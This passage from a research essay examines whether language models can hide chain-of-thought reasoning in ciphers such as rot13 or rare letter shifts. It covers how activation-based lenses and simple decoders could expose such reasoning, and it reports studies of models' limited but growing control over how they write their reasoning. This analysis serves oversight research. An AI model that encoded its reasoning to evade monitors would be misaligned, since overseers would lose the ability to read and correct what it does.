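If a model works internally in something close to English, it still has to convert each word into the cipher and later read it back. A model trained on a lot of rot13 has had practice at both. With a rare cipher, the model might choose the right English word at layer 58 and then encode it incorrectly in the last 20 layers, or encode it correctly and misread it a few steps later.

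The results for Swahili and Telugu are a reason to doubt that rarity affects only the conversion. The comparison is loose, though, because the problems were also written in those languages, while a model reasoning in a cipher can usually read the question in English.

Fine-tuning two copies of a model, one on rot13 and the other on a shift of 12, would help settle this. If the lens showed the right English words equally often in both copies, but the shift-12 copy made more spelling mistakes, the problem would be in converting the words to cipher. If the lens also showed the right words less often in the shift-12 copy, the rare cipher would be interfering with the reasoning. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

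### Why the rot13 model may be a special case

Fang and Marks warn that their training method may have favoured the result they found. Because the training examples were the model's own reasoning put into rot13, the simplest thing for the model to learn was to keep reasoning as before and add a conversion at the end. They also used low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. They didn't train the output matrix, so the rows that the lens uses to find English words didn't change.

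Reinforcement learning could instead produce a shorthand that doesn't correspond to English word for word, because a model rewarded only for right answers has no English transcript to imitate. The lens could then produce nonsense even if the model were reasoning well. Fang and Marks think that in practice unreadable reasoning is more likely to come from reinforcement learning, which limits how useful their result is.

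### What this means for people who read chains of thought

Someone who recognises rot13 doesn't need the lens, since a simple program recovers the exact text without the invented details of a reconstruction. The program can also decode a rare shift by trying all 25 and keeping the one that gives English.

Methods based on activations would be more useful when nobody recognises the cipher. They require access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outside readers of a commercial model's reasoning don't. They could also serve as a warning, because a model is probably using a code if its visible text is gibberish but its middle layers contain clear English.

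A rare cipher is harder to recognise, but models also appear to reason less accurately in it. A model that hid its reasoning this way would probably do worse on problems that need many written steps. This gives overseers some protection, although fine-tuning could weaken it, and it doesn't apply to problems the model can solve without writing anything down.

### How much control do models have over their reasoning?

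A model that knows a cipher can hide its reasoning in it only if it can also change how it writes its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at this. The researchers gave 13 reasoning models problems along with an instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The leading models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, but continued to break it.

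Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. More reinforcement learning also reduced it, by a factor of more than ten in one small open-weight model. Reasoning in English seems similarly hard to change. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), when two models that could use tools were instructed to reason in the language of the task, they did so less than 1% of the time.

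OpenAI's newer model has overtaken the March result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning instead of falling, and OpenAI hasn't found out why. Control still declines as reasoning gets longer, which the UK AI Security Institute also found in its own tests.

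Astra can alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout a chain of thought and still solve the problem. Like writing in a cipher, this requires control over individual letters, but it doesn't change how words are spelled. So it doesn't show that Astra could reason in a rare cipher, though it does mean that a model's unwillingness to depart from ordinary writing is a less reliable safeguard.

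Astra also relies less on written reasoning. The Institute estimated its time horizon on competition mathematics problems without written reasoning at about 31 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do more without written steps loses less when it writes them in a cipher it handles badly.
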